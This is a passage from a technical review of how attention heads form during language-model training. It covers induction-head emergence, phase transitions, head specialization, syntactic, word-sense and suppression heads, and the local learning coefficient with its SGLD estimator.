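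The three emerge in reverse order, with γ first, then β, then α. Untrained attention is uniform, so the second layer at first outputs an average of everything in the context. That average contains the correct label, diluted by a factor of about N, so passing it on improves the model's predictions a little. This gives γ a gradient even when every weight is zero, whereas the product model would never move from an exact zero. Once γ has grown, β can improve by using the faint trace of each item that uniform attention in the first layer leaves at its label. This signal is diluted twice, so it is about N² times weaker than an undiluted one. When β and γ are both large, α has a strong gradient and grows quickly.

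When the number of pairs, N, is large, the time until γ emerges is proportional to N, and the time until the whole induction head emerges is proportional to N². Doubling N therefore makes the head take about four times as long to emerge. The proof also requires that only the three parameters can change, that all vectors are at right angles to each other, and that the question is always about the last pair.

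In language models, by contrast, induction heads emerge in fewer steps when the context is longer. According to Aoyama and colleagues' formula, doubling the context size reduces the number of steps before emergence by about 35%, but increases the number of tokens by about 30%. They explain that a longer context makes the right token harder to find, but also puts more tokens into each step and contains more repeated pairs. Muşat and colleagues' model isolates the difficulty of finding the right token.

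### An abrupt change in a single head

The explanations so far involve parts that depend on each other. In *Phase Transitions in Attention*, Lavie, Fischer and colleagues (2026) found that one head learning one pattern can also change abruptly. Their model has one layer and one head, and it must output the preceding token at each position in a random sequence, the same task that the previous-token head performs in an induction circuit.

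The theory uses Bayesian inference to identify the most probable attention pattern, given P training sequences and a prior that favors small weights. This is the pattern with the lowest score S, which is the sum of the pattern's error on the data and a penalty for the size of the weights it needs. Because the task is symmetric, two numbers are enough to describe a pattern: how strongly the head attends to all positions equally, and how strongly it attends to the previous position.

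Lavie and colleagues use the physicists' distinction between two kinds of phase transition. Two simple curves illustrate it, where m is the strength of a pattern and r is a number that falls as the amount of data grows:

- **Second-order:** S = (r/2)m² + m⁴/4. While r is positive, the lowest point is at m = 0. Once r is negative, it is at m = √(−r). At r = −0.01, m is only 0.1, so the pattern grows from zero without a jump.
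- **First-order:** S = (r/2)m² − m⁴ + m⁶/2. At r = 1 this equals (m²/2)(1 − m²)², which is zero at both m = 0 and m = 1. Just above r = 1 the lowest point is at m = 0, and just below it is near m = 1. The most probable pattern jumps from one to the other.

Softmax attention behaves like the second curve. Its weights must add up to one, so before training it already attends to all positions equally. All it can learn here is how far to shift from uniform attention to copying. The benefit of copying depends on the attention weights, but the penalty depends on the softmax's inputs. For sequences of length L and a copying strength a well below its maximum, the penalty is roughly proportional to the square of ln(1 + √L · a), which rises steeply at first and then flattens. At a certain amount of data, the benefit of strong copying already exceeds its penalty, while the benefit of slight copying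 doesn't. The score then has two low points, and the lowest point jumps abruptly from one to the other.

Linear attention leaves out the softmax and uses the scores, divided by L, as weights. These weights don't have to add up to one and can all be zero, so uniform attention can grow from zero. Once there is enough data, even a little uniform attention reduces the error, and it emerges in a second-order transition. With more data, the pattern shifts gradually from uniform attention to copying, which physicists call a crossover rather than a transition.

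Networks trained with Adam, a standard version of gradient descent, behaved as the theory predicted. With softmax attention, the loss dropped suddenly at about 300 training sequences. With linear attention, uniform attention had appeared by about 100 sequences (its predicted start was 23), and copying gradually took over from about 300.

Each point on these curves is a different network trained on a different number of sequences, so the theory doesn't describe a single training run. The comparison with the phase change is still reasonable, because a language model sees more data as training goes on. The theory also covers only the previous-token head, with random tokens and the right answer supplied at every position.

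Lavie and colleagues conclude that a first-order transition gives no warning, which would make some new abilities impossible to predict from measurements of the model. This is too strong for large language models, because the transition is perfectly sharp only in an infinitely large system. Xu's measurements of Pythia 1B also show that the outputs of a future induction head can change a great deal before the head has any preference for the induction target.

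### What the training text contributes

Two studies of language models suggest that sudden changes depend on how common certain patterns are throughout the training text, rather than on a few special batches.

Aoyama and colleagues describe these patterns with two numbers. Frequency is the share of tokens that repeat an earlier token A that was followed by a different token B. Reliability is the share of those repeats that are also followed by B. The team generated text from the word-pair statistics of web pages, adjusted the two numbers, and trained 60 small models on this text.

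Induction heads formed only when both numbers were high enough. The fitted boundary is

reliability ≈ 0.156 × frequency^−0.378

so a frequency of 10% calls for a reliability of about 37%, and a frequency of 1% for about 89%. Reliability counts for more than frequency. With a frequency of 10% and a reliability of 50%, 5% of tokens complete a repeated pair, and induction heads formed. Swapping the two values leaves that 5% unchanged, but no induction heads formed. The model apparently needs copying to be a good bet when the chance arises, and it matters less how often the chance arises.

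Repetition alone wasn't enough. In fully artificial text where each token was independent of the one before, apart from the imposed repetitions, no head passed the prefix-matching test even with both numbers at 90%, though other measures showed partial induction. Two further properties of natural language, having a few very common words and having groups of words that behave alike, made a difference only near the boundary.

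*Mechanistic Data Attribution* uses influence functions, which estimate from gradients how much each training sample changed a head's behavior. In Pythia models with 14 to 160 million parameters, the samples that contributed most to induction heads were highly repetitive: XML, LaTeX, code, database rows, and strings of meaningless repeated characters. In the smallest model, the top 10% of samples accounted for up to half of the total influence.

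The researchers then retrained the models. Blocking the most influential samples, at most 10% of the total, made the induction heads form later, and duplicating those samples made them form earlier. Blocking or duplicating random samples had little effect. In either case the heads ended with similar scores, so the influential samples affected when the heads formed much more than whether they formed.

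The influential samples were spread evenly across the 100-step intervals of the period studied, rather than clustered around the jump. That period covered only the time around the heads' emergence. The team also replaced the influential samples from steps 1,400 to 1,500 with ones from steps 1,000 to 1,100, 1,300 to 1,400, or 1,900 to 2,000. All three sets worked better than random replacements. The induction score still rose even when the team blocked 95% of the samples at random.

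This fits the product model well. In that model, the target never changes, and the loss drops suddenly because the parts have grown large enough to reinforce one another. The paper describes steady accumulation up to a threshold, but its experiments don't test what happens inside the network as it approaches that threshold. They therefore don't show whether the cause is interacting parts, as in Singh and colleagues' models, or a jump within one head, as in the Bayesian theory.

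### How similar heads separate

Largely the same samples influenced different induction heads. Samples chosen for their effect on one induction head affected other induction heads about ten times as much as they affected heads of other types. The data therefore affects similar heads in similar ways, so something else must cause them to diverge.

Sagitova, Duranthon and Zdeborová (2026), in *Specialization of softmax attention heads*, analyzed how this can happen. In their setup, each sequence contains several tokens of pure noise and one token with a weak signal added, and a single-layer model has to return the token with the signal. The model's output is the plain average of its heads' outputs. Each head learns only one vector, which determines the tokens it attends to.

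In the simplest version, the signal has two components. One always points in the same direction, and the other points along a second direction with a random sign. Training then has two phases:

1. All heads turn toward the constant direction. The average gradient points that way from the start, so this takes a short time that doesn't depend on D, the number of dimensions.
2. The heads split along the second direction. Some come to favor signals with a plus sign and others signals with a minus sign.

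In a simulation with two heads and 10,000 dimensions, the first phase began at about time 1 and the split at about time 10, where time is the number of steps multiplied by the learning rate.

The split takes longer because identical heads get identical gradients. If the heads started out exactly alike, and training had no random noise, they would stay alike forever. Random starting weights give them tiny differences, of size about 1/√D, which grow exponentially at some rate c. The heads therefore separate after a time of about

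ln(√D) / c

Increasing the dimension D from 10,000 to a million raises ln(√D) from 4.6 to 6.9, so the wait is only 50% longer. On a graph, the heads seem to move together for a long time and then separate suddenly, although their differences grow at the same relative rate throughout. Sagitova and colleagues conjecture that the split becomes perfectly sharp as D goes to infinity. They support this with a heuristic argument and simulations rather than a proof.

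Heads stay more alike when a task gives more reward for what they can all do in the same way. The researchers measured the cosine similarity of two trained heads, which is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions. It rose with the strength of the constant component and fell with the strength of the component that changes sign. For example, heads pointing along (2, 1) and (2, −1) have a similarity of 0.6, while heads along (1, 2) and (1, −2) have a similarity of −0.6. The paper calls this similarity "specialization", which is confusing because a higher value means that the heads are more alike.

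When the signal has several variable components, the heads split along the strongest component first and the weakest last. In a larger group of heads, some move further from the average direction than any do in a smaller group. But many of the extra heads are redundant. With H heads and F components, about H − F heads could be removed without much loss.

A softmax head must always attend to something, so a head that doesn't match the current signal adds noise to the average. The researchers also tested a form of attention that lets mismatched heads switch off. With it, each head tended to learn one component, whereas ordinary softmax heads learned mixtures. Similarly, when the signal was a handwritten digit among patches of noise, softmax heads responded to blends of several digits, while heads with the alternative attention responded to distinct digits. How neatly heads specialize therefore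 depends on the attention formula as well as the data.

These results may not apply to full transformers, where later layers can filter out a redundant head's output. In other simplified models, which learn linear regression from examples in the prompt, redundant heads do almost no harm.

Heads can change groups after the first split. In runs with eight heads, too many sometimes landed in one group by chance. Some of them later moved to the other group, which evened out the two and lowered the loss.

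## How heads for grammar, word meaning and suppression emerge

Induction heads appear early and suddenly, and in-context learning improves at the same time. Researchers have looked for the same pattern in heads that link words by grammar, heads that help determine which meaning of a word applies, and heads that suppress a wrong answer. These roles also tend to appear early, though some appear more suddenly than others. One group of new heads temporarily makes the model worse at a task.

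### Syntactic attention in BERT

*Sudden Drops in the Loss* (Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues, 2023) studied BERT, an older kind of language model that fills in hidden words. Its heads can attend to both earlier and later words. Some learn to attend along grammatical relations, for example from an adjective to its noun.

To score this, the researchers used sentences in which each word is linked to a "parent", the word it modifies. A word's predicted parent is the word that shares the strongest attention with it, in either direction. For each type of relation, they picked the head with the most accurate predictions. The unlabeled attachment score (UAS) is the share of all parents that these heads predict correctly. If the best head for adjectives finds 8 of 10 parents and the best head for objects finds 12 of 20, the UAS is 20/30, or 67%. Because the score uses the best head for each relation,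 it can't show whether the same heads are the most accurate at the next checkpoint.

The study measured grammatical ability with BLiMP, a test of 67 sets of sentence pairs such as "These patients do respect themselves" and "These patients do respect himself". The model gets a pair right if it gives the acceptable sentence a higher probability, so guessing scores 50%.

In all three training runs, UAS jumped at around step 20,000 and then leveled off. BLiMP accuracy rose sharply soon afterwards, and the loss fell steeply until about step 30,000. Each step covered about 131,000 tokens, so the steep drop in loss lasted from roughly 2.6 to 3.9 billion tokens. This range is within the window Olsson and colleagues gave for induction heads, but that may be a coincidence because the models and the training task are very different. The jumps remained when Chen and colleagues replaced accuracy with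 continuous measures.

The order of events suggests that grammatical ability depends on syntactic attention. But across 25 finished BERT models with different seeds, UAS did not correlate with BLiMP accuracy or with the loss. Chen and colleagues therefore intervened in training itself. They added a term to the loss that penalized or rewarded attention between grammatically linked words, with these results after 100,000 steps:

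| Attention between linked words | Loss | BLiMP accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 1.77 | 74% |
| Rewarded throughout | 2.39 | 74% |
| Penalized throughout | 2.02 | 67% |
| Penalized for the first 3,000 steps | 1.75 | 75% |

They conclude that syntactic attention is necessary for grammatical ability. The permanent penalty did prevent the sudden rise in BLiMP accuracy, but the model still scored 67%, well above chance, so it learned a good deal of grammar some other way. The penalty also discourages attention to nearby words in general, because linked words are often adjacent, and the penalized models did rely more on distant context. Some of the damage may come from losing local context.

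The penalty's effect depended on when it was lifted. Under the penalty, the loss began a separate early drop at about step 6,000, which Chen and colleagues attribute to an alternative strategy based on long-range context. When they lifted the penalty at step 3,000, syntactic attention appeared sooner and more strongly than usual. Model quality improved slightly, but the gain faded with longer training. When they kept the penalty well past step 6,000, the jump in UAS never occurred. Whether heads take up a role can therefore depend on what the rest of the model has already learned.

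Later work has extended these findings to models that predict the next token. *Language Models Grow Less Humanlike beyond Phase Transition* (2025) treats syntactic heads and induction heads as parts of a single early transition. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a model's predictions match human reading times best around this transition. The match then gets worse, although the model keeps getting better at predicting text. *Attention Head Specialization* (2026) returns to BERT and varies the amount of data instead of the training time to find how many sequences a small model needs before distinct syntactic heads emerge.

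The causal evidence from finished models is weaker. *Do Syntax Heads Influence Model Behavior?* (2026) reports interventions on heads that attend from verbs to their subjects. On only one of two measures did these change the model's grammatical predictions more than interventions on random heads. Information about the subject also reached the prediction by other routes.

### Different heads for different constructions

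An average score on BLiMP hides large differences between constructions. In *How Large Language Models Get Stuck*, Manna, Snyder and Tabor (2026) trained a model on 100 million words and tracked its preferences in all 67 categories. In 34 of them, the model preferred the acceptable sentences from early in training. In nine, it first preferred the unacceptable sentences but later corrected this. In the other 24, it preferred the unacceptable sentences early and continued to do so, though some of these failures reflect badly matched test sentences. The researchers did not measure individual heads, but their results make it unlikely that a model learns all of grammar at once through one set of heads.

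Muckatira, Shivagunde and colleagues (2026), in *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models*, studied attention heads for five constructions. They trained small models for 2,000 steps and saved a checkpoint every 100. They divided the test pairs by whether the decisive phrase, such as "this sketch", had occurred word for word in the training text. In their main 60-million-parameter model, accuracy on new phrases usually reached 80% between 100 and 900 steps later than accuracy on phrases from the training text. Random divisions of the same pairs rarely produced such a delay.

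For each head, they measured attention from the decisive word to the earlier word it depends on. They compared step 100 with the checkpoint at which accuracy on new phrases reached 80%. The largest increases were in different places:

| Construction | Head with the largest increase | Increase in attention |
|---|---|---|
| Determiner and noun ("this sketch") | Layer 2, head 7 | 0.81 |
| Subject and verb, with the noun varied | Layer 5, head 0 | 0.63 |
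| "There is soon to be…" | Layer 5, head 3 | 0.61 |
| Subject and verb, with the verb varied | Layer 6, head 2 | 0.35 |
| Irregular past forms ("went", "gone") | Layer 6, head 2 | 0.35 |

Only a few of the 64 heads had large increases for any one construction. Decreases were more widespread, with about 15 heads losing 0.4 or more on the "There is" sentences. At step 100, many heads still followed simple positional patterns, so part of this loss probably comes from those patterns fading.

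The change in behavior was gradual. For determiners and nouns, Muckatira and colleagues tracked the log-probability of the acceptable sentence minus that of the unacceptable one. The average difference rose from −2.34 at step 200 to −0.82 at step 400, +0.57 at step 600 and +3.12 at step 2,000. The training loss also fell smoothly.

These abilities probably did not depend on induction heads. Accuracy on new phrases typically reached 80% between steps 600 and 1,100. The formula from Aoyama and colleagues predicts that, with the batch and context size used here, induction heads start to form later, at about step 1,800. Muckatira and colleagues did not ablate any of the heads in the table, so it is unknown whether the abilities depended on them.

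### Word meaning

A model has to use context to tell the animal in "friendly lamb" from the meat in "marinated lamb". *Start Making Sense(s)* (Rivière and Trott, 2025) tracked this ability in Pythia during training, using 504 pairs of sentences that share an ambiguous noun. People had rated how closely related the two uses of each noun were. Rivière and Trott measured the distance between the model's two vectors for the noun, then calculated how much of the variation in the human ratings these distances explained (R²). By the end of training, R² was 0.15 in the 14-million-parameter model and 0.52 in the 410-million-parameter one. Agreement among people was 0.64.

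In the 14M model, R² rose sharply around steps 1,000 and 2,000, which brought it close to its final value. The 410M model kept improving long afterwards. Two of the 14M model's 24 heads, heads 1 and 2 in layer 3, increased their attention to the disambiguating word as R² rose. By the end of training, head 2 put 76% of the noun's attention on that word.

In the original sentences, the disambiguating word always comes just before the noun, so a previous-token head would also score well. Rivière and Trott therefore tested the heads on changed sentences. In "friendly sort of lamb", head 1 still attended to "friendly", but head 2 attended mainly to "of". Head 2 is largely a previous-token head, though it attended somewhat more to disambiguating words than to preceding words in general. Neither head reliably attended to the disambiguating word when it was a verb, as in "He polished the case". The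 410M model had several heads that passed all these tests, such as head 14 in layer 1.

To test whether the heads mattered, Rivière and Trott set their query and key matrices to zero, which stops the text from affecting where a head attends. In the 14M model, this lowered R² more than doing the same to other heads in the layer, and the difference was about a fifth of the intact model's R². In the 410M model, they chose the six heads that had done best in the attention tests and looked most like general disambiguation heads. The difference was only about 0.001, and it disappeared in the layer that best matched human ratings. Other heads among the model's 384 may do the same job.

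In the 14M model, ablating head 1 did more damage earlier in training and ablating head 2 did more later. Rivière and Trott tentatively call this "passing the baton". The ablations show that the model's reliance shifted, but the tests with changed sentences suggest that head 2 didn't take over the same computation. In nine more runs with different seeds, attention to the disambiguating word rose at about the same time, but the strongest head was in layer 3 in about half the runs and in layer 4 in the rest.

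### Copying first, suppression later

Some heads help by lowering the logit of a wrong answer. Dahiya and Blondin (2026), in *Copying Before Suppression*, studied these heads using unfinished sentences that name two people and then repeat one of the names. In one example, Mary and John go to a store, and the sentence breaks off after "John gave a drink to". The correct next word is "Mary", the name that occurs once. Dahiya and Blondin compared only the logits of the two names, so chance accuracy is 50%.

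Early in training, Pythia models preferred the wrong one of two names more often than chance. Accuracy fell to 32% in the 160M model and 29% in the 410M model at step 2,000, and to 36% in the 1B model at step 1,000, before recovering to near 100%. The dip also occurred in nine other runs of the 160M model. In the 160M model, loss on ordinary text kept falling during the dip, and neither name was the top prediction on about 99% of prompts.

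Heads that copy the repeated name caused part of the dip. Dahiya and Blondin selected 21 such heads in the 160M model and replaced their outputs with averages from sentences in which no name repeats. This raised the logit of the correct name relative to the wrong one by 0.80, and similar replacements helped in the two larger models. Changing only the name that the heads read at its first mention made them promote the new name, which shows that these heads copy names. Newly learned copying therefore made the model worse at this task, as it also did in Olsson and colleagues' *Harry Potter* example.

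The head that later does most to suppress the wrong name was almost inactive during the dip. In the 160M model this is head 9 in layer 8:

| Step | Attention to the repeated name | Direct effect on that name's logit |
|---|---|---|
| 512 | 0.047 | −0.005 |
| 1,000 | 0.021 | −0.016 |
| 2,000 (lowest accuracy) | 0.009 | −0.034 |
| 3,000 | 0.849 | −1.338 |
| 5,000 | 0.692 | −4.590 |
| 143,000 | 0.934 | −6.220 |

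The head's attention fell, rose sharply, fell again and then recovered. Between steps 3,000 and 5,000, it dropped by almost a fifth while the head's effect on the logit more than tripled. The contrast is greater in the 410M model, where the suppression head's attention fell from 0.72 at step 3,000 to 0.34 at the end of training, while its effect strengthened from −0.25 to −2.1. Judged by attention alone, this head would appear to be losing its role.

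In the finished 160M model, replacing the suppression head's output with an average reduced the correct name's lead from 3.79 to 1.13, but accuracy was still 78%. Other heads therefore contribute, including ones that promote the correct name. Dahiya and Blondin also copied the head's final weights into the step-2,000 model and left everything else unchanged. Accuracy rose from 32% to 69%, and the correct name's lead closed 35% of the gap between its early and final values. Copying eight random heads instead had no such benefit. Multiplying the early head's own output by 16 only raised accuracy to 36%, so the head had to learn a different computation, not just strengthen the one it had.

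Two GPT-2 models also developed suppression late, each in a different head. Subject-verb agreement showed no comparable reversal. It is still unclear why copying comes first, but the training data alone could explain it. In a small artificial task with a common copying rule and a rare exception, accuracy on the exceptions dipped below chance in all ten runs.

The copying heads became helpful later in the 160M model's training, when replacing the outputs of the same 21 heads made the answers worse instead of better. Their computation may have changed, or the heads around them may have started to use what they copy.

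### Which heads caused the ability?

The strongest evidence about a single head comes from the suppression experiments, because removing the head weakened the ability and transplanting the head partly restored it. Chen and colleagues provide the only evidence here that blocking a pattern during training keeps an ability from developing normally, but their penalty acted on all heads at once. Ablations show that word-sense heads contribute clearly in the 14M model and almost nothing in the 410M model. For the five grammatical constructions, the only evidence is that attention and accuracy changed over the same period.

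Syntactic attention in BERT and the suppression head emerged abruptly, while the five constructions developed gradually. Part of this difference may come from how often the researchers saved checkpoints. Muckatira and colleagues' checkpoints are at most 13 million tokens apart, far closer than the public Pythia ones. In a separate 160M run with a checkpoint every 50 steps around the dip, Dahiya and Blondin found that the copying heads were clearly harmful by step 1,800, but a group of suppression heads was not clearly helpful until step 6,000.

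## The local learning coefficient and its refined versions

The local learning coefficient (LLC) measures how precisely a model's weights must be set to keep the loss low. Unlike most tests of an attention head, it doesn't require researchers to start with a role in mind, such as copying a name or attending to the previous word. *The Local Learning Coefficient* (Lau, Furman and colleagues, 2023) defined the LLC and showed how to estimate it for large networks. *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* (Wang, Hoogland and colleagues, 2024) adapted it to single heads and to chosen kinds of text.

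### Volume near the trained weights

Let w* be the trained weights and L(w) the average loss at weights w. Assume for now that w* is a local minimum, so no nearby weights have a lower loss. For a small tolerance t, V(t) is the volume of all nearby weights whose loss is less than L(w*) + t. This volume shrinks as t shrinks, and the LLC, written λ, measures how fast:

λ = −lim log₂ [V(t/2) / V(t)], as t goes to 0

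If halving the tolerance leaves half the volume, λ is 1. If it leaves a quarter, λ is 2.

If a model has a single weight w and its loss is w², the loss is at most t for every w from −√t to √t, an interval of length 2t^(1/2). Halving t multiplies this length by 2^(−1/2), so the local learning coefficient λ is 1/2. With a loss of w⁴, the length is 2t^(1/4), and λ is 1/4.

| Loss near the minimum | Volume within t | Share left when t is halved | λ |
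|---|---|---|---|
| w² | 2t^(1/2) | 71% | 1/2 |
| w⁴ | 2t^(1/4) | 84% | 1/4 |
| Flat (no effect on the loss) | constant | 100% | 0 |
| w₁² + w₂² | πt | 50% | 1 |
| d squares added together | proportional to t^(d/2) | 2^(−d/2) | d/2 |

When the loss is a sum of terms in separate weights, their coefficients add up. A flat direction therefore adds nothing, and d ordinary quadratic directions give d/2. Products behave differently. A loss of w₁²w₂⁴ has a λ of only 1/4, because it stays at zero whenever either weight is zero. (For some products, V(t) also contains a power of log t, but this doesn't change the limit.)

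Neural networks have many flat directions. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues, 2026) derives formulas for the learning coefficient λ in small networks whose hidden neurons square their inputs. Doubling all the weights into such a neuron quadruples its output, and dividing the weights out of it by four cancels the change, so one direction per neuron is flat. A neuron with 20 input weights and 10 output weights therefore typically contributes 29/2 to λ instead of 30/2.

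Sumio Watanabe developed singular learning theory, the statistics of models like these, in which different weights can give exactly the same predictions. Classical statistics assumes that this doesn't happen.

### Why a lower value means a simpler solution

One reason is that λ is the number of extra bits needed to specify weights with half the remaining error. Picking out a region that fills an eighth of a space takes three bits, because 2³ = 8, so λ is 3 when halving the error shrinks the region of suitable weights to an eighth of its size. A solution with a low λ works even if its weights are only roughly right.

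The other reason comes from Bayesian inference, which weighs all possible weights by how well they explain n examples. It prefers the solution with the lowest free energy, which for large n is approximately

F = n L(w*) + λ ln n

Among solutions with equal loss, the one with the lowest λ is favored, which *Patterning* (2026) describes as internal model selection. A simpler solution, meaning one with lower λ, can be favored even if its loss is slightly higher. Suppose its loss is 0.001 nats higher and its λ is 10 lower. With 10,000 examples, the higher loss counts 10 nats against it and the lower λ counts 92 in its favor, so the simpler solution is favored. With a million examples, these figures become 1,000 and 138, and the preference reverses. The switch happens at about 117,000 examples.

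This is a statement about datasets of different sizes. Cullen and colleagues warn against reading it as a description of training on one fixed dataset, where the path gradient descent takes also matters. Lau and colleagues suspect that ordinary training also favors a low λ, but the proof covers only Bayesian learning.

"Simple" also means simple for a particular model. In reply to a critic, Lau and colleagues constructed a model with one weight between 0 and 1:

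f(x, w) = w⁸ f₁(x) + (1 − w⁸) f₂(x)

Here f₁ is a simple function, such as returning the input unchanged, and f₂ is a random lookup table. The model computes the table at w = 0, where small changes in w have almost no effect, so the table has a λ of 1/16. The simple function, at w = 1, has a λ of 1/2. By this measure the lookup table is the simpler solution, even though it takes longer to write down. The paper describes the example as contrived and conjectures that λ may track a more general kind of simplicity in neural networks.

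### How it differs from counting parameters or measuring curvature

Unlike a parameter count, the local learning coefficient (LLC) can assign different complexities to different solutions of the same model. It equals half the parameter count only if the loss grows quadratically in every direction around the solution, and it is lower if some directions are flatter.

Curvature measures how sharply the loss bends at the minimum. Losses of w² and 100w² differ in curvature by a factor of 100, and the range of w that keeps the loss within a given tolerance is ten times narrower for the second. But halving the tolerance shrinks both ranges by the same proportion, so λ is 1/2 for both. Conversely, w⁴ and a flat direction both have zero curvature at the minimum but different values of λ. Curvature does set a lower limit on λ, which is at least r/2 if r independent directions have nonzero curvature.

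Curvature also depends on how the model is parameterized. In many networks, multiplying one layer's weights by ten and dividing the next layer's by ten leaves every prediction unchanged but alters the curvature. Lau and colleagues proved that λ stays the same under any smooth, reversible change of variables that preserves the loss.

### One head, one kind of text

To apply the measure to a head, Wang and colleagues split the weights into v, the weights inside the head, and u, everything else. They freeze u at its trained values u* and vary only v:

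V(t) = volume of all v near v* with L(u*, v) − L(u*, v*) < t

The λ computed from this volume is the weight-refined LLC. For the data-refined LLC, all the weights vary, but L is the loss on a chosen kind of text, such as code. Combining the two refinements gives the weight- and data-refined LLC, which measures how much information a head holds about the patterns in that text. All three are called refined LLCs, or rLLCs.

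For example, suppose a head has two weights, v₁ used only for code and v₂ used only for prose. If the loss is v₁² on code and v₂² on prose, the head's λ is 1 on a mixture of the two but 1/2 on code alone.

The weight-refined λ values of separate heads need not add up to the value for the heads together. Suppose two heads have one weight each, a and b. If the loss is (a + b)², each head has a λ of 1/2, but the pair also has a λ of 1/2 because a can rise while b falls by the same amount without changing the loss. If the loss is a²b² and both weights are zero, each head has a λ of 0, because changing one weight has no effect on the loss while the other is frozen at zero. The pair has a λ of 1/2. A head's value therefore depends partly on the rest of the model, and it can change even when the head doesn't.

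### The estimator

Nobody can compute these volumes directly for a model with millions of weights. Researchers instead perturb the weights at random and measure how much the loss rises. The estimate is

λ̂ = nβ × [average of Lₙ(w) over the samples − Lₙ(w*)]

where Lₙ is the loss on n examples. The samples w come from a distribution proportional to

exp( −nβ Lₙ(w) − (γ/2) ‖w − w*‖² )

The formula has three ingredients:

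- The bracket is the excess loss, the average amount by which perturbing the weights raises the loss.
- β is the inverse temperature. A larger nβ keeps the samples closer to the minimum, which shrinks the excess loss. Multiplying by nβ at the front compensates for this.
- γ is the localization strength, which pulls the samples toward w* and so keeps them in its neighborhood.

If V(t) is proportional to t^λ, the volume with excess loss close to t is proportional to t^(λ−1). Sampling weights this volume by e^(−nβt), so the average of t is λ/(nβ). Multiplying this average by nβ gives the volume exponent λ.

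A quadratic loss provides a check on the estimate. If the loss is the sum of the squares of d weights and localization is negligible, each weight follows a normal distribution with variance 1/(2nβ), so the average excess loss is d/(2nβ). Multiplying by nβ gives an estimate of d/2, which is the correct value.

To draw the samples, Lau and colleagues use stochastic-gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), which resembles ordinary training with added noise. It starts at w* and repeats the update

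Δw = (ε/2) [ −nβ ∇L(w) + γ(w* − w) ] + random noise with variance ε

where ε is the step size and ∇L(w) is the gradient on a small random batch. The gradient pushes the loss down, the second term pulls the weights back toward w*, and the noise spreads them out. Researchers record the loss at each step, usually discarding the early steps before it levels off. For a weight-refined estimate, they update only the head's weights. For a data-refined one, they draw the batches from the chosen text. Each step costs about as much as a step of training, and Wang and colleagues used four runs of 200 steps per estimate.

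The following numbers are invented. Two heads in the same model are sampled with nβ = 30:

| | Head A | Head B |
|---|---|---|
| Loss on all text, trained weights | 3.20 | 3.20 |
| Average loss on all text, samples | 3.50 | 3.30 |
| Estimate for all text | 30 × 0.30 = 9 | 30 × 0.10 = 3 |
| Loss on code, trained weights | 2.10 | 2.10 |
| Average loss on code, samples | 2.25 | 2.50 |
| Estimate for code | 30 × 0.15 = 4.5 | 30 × 0.40 = 12 |

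Head A holds more information about text in general, and head B holds more about code. The two numbers don't measure what the heads do, so finding that out still requires attention patterns, ablations and examples.

### Checkpoints that are not minima

The definition assumes that w* is a local minimum, but the loss is still falling in the middle of training. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this and add that there is no clear way to tell whether a checkpoint is at a minimum.

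The estimate can be too low if the checkpoint isn't at a minimum. Suppose the loss is w² and training has only reached w = 0.2. Without localization, the samples spread around the true minimum at zero, and many have a lower loss than the checkpoint. With nβ = 30, the estimate is 0.5 − 30 × 0.2² = −0.7, although λ is a volume-scaling exponent and can't be negative. At w = 0.1, the estimate is 0.2, which looks reasonable but is still below the correct value of 0.5.

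Sampling can also leave the solution being studied. *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (2023) reports that some SGLD runs in a toy model moved to a different solution with a lower loss. Smaller steps helped but required longer runs. Stronger localization also helps, but Lau and colleagues warn that it can overwhelm the gradient, so that the samples no longer reflect the shape of the loss.

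Wang and colleagues reply that, despite this problem, the estimates have given a useful signal about development in several studies. The strength of this practical defense depends on whether other methods confirm what the estimates suggest about particular heads.

### Unknown true values

Researchers can test the estimator on models whose theoretical values are known, mainly deep linear networks, which are stacks of matrices with no nonlinearity between them. Lau and colleagues tested more than 500 of these networks, with up to 100 million parameters, and the estimates closely matched the theoretical values. The match remained close when they used weights found by training instead of a known minimum.

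The true local learning coefficients of transformers are unknown. Exact calculation requires an algebraic procedure that is intractable for most models. *Exact Algebraic Computation of Learning Coefficients for Two-Dimensional Singular Models* (2026) gives a general algorithm, but only for models with two parameters. *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks* (2026) gives only upper bounds for three-layer networks.

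Wang and colleagues therefore rely on the order of their estimates and don't claim that the values themselves are accurate. If one head has a higher estimate than another, they expect its true value to be higher too. Lau and colleagues likewise compare values only between models measured in the same way.

Hitchcock and Hoogland (2025), in *From Global to Local*, tested this defense on deep linear networks. They compared five sampling methods by accuracy and by how often each ranked pairs of values correctly. Plain SGLD could give accurate averages, but only at step sizes where many runs broke down numerically. Methods that adjust each weight's step size based on the size of recent gradients were accurate and ranked values correctly over a wider range of settings.

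The errors also depended on the kind of minimum, with SGLD estimates too low at the flattest minima and accurate at more typical ones. Since the flattest minima have the lowest true values, this error exaggerates the difference between the two kinds but doesn't reverse their order. This is mildly reassuring, but the result concerns average errors in linear networks.

Hitchcock and Hoogland also estimated weight-refined LLCs for individual heads in a four-layer, attention-only transformer. The adaptive method RMSProp-SGLD gave consistent curves over training, but plain SGLD didn't. When the step size was too large, the adaptive method failed visibly, while plain SGLD could return plausible but wrong values. Wang and colleagues used plain SGLD on a smaller model. The problems with plain SGLD don't refute their results, but repeating the measurements with an adaptive sampler would be a valuable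 check. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) already uses an adaptive sampler.

### Dependence on the settings

In theory, β should be 1/ln n, which makes nβ about 72,000 for a million examples. Wang and colleagues set nβ to 30, with γ = 200 and ε = 0.001. At this lower nβ, the samples spread further from the minimum, so the estimate describes the loss at a coarser scale than the limit in the definition does.

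Localization adds another distortion. For a loss of cw², the true λ is 1/2 whatever the value of c, but the estimator gives

λ̂ = ½ × 2nβc / (2nβc + γ)

With Wang and colleagues' nβ and γ, this is 0.48 for c = 100, 0.12 for c = 1 and 0.0015 for c = 0.01, so gently curved directions add very little to the estimate. The estimate therefore depends on curvature, although λ doesn't. It could wrongly rank a head with a few steeply curved directions above a head with many gently curved ones, even though the second head has the higher λ.

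The same effect makes the estimate less sensitive to rare patterns. If code made up only a thousandth of the text, the theoretical λ would still fully count a weight used only for code, but that weight would hardly change the estimate. *Modes of Sequence Models and Learning Coefficients* (2025) proves that if replacing the text distribution with a simplified version barely changes the gradients, SGLD follows nearly the same path on both. The estimate may then describe the simplified text rather than the original.

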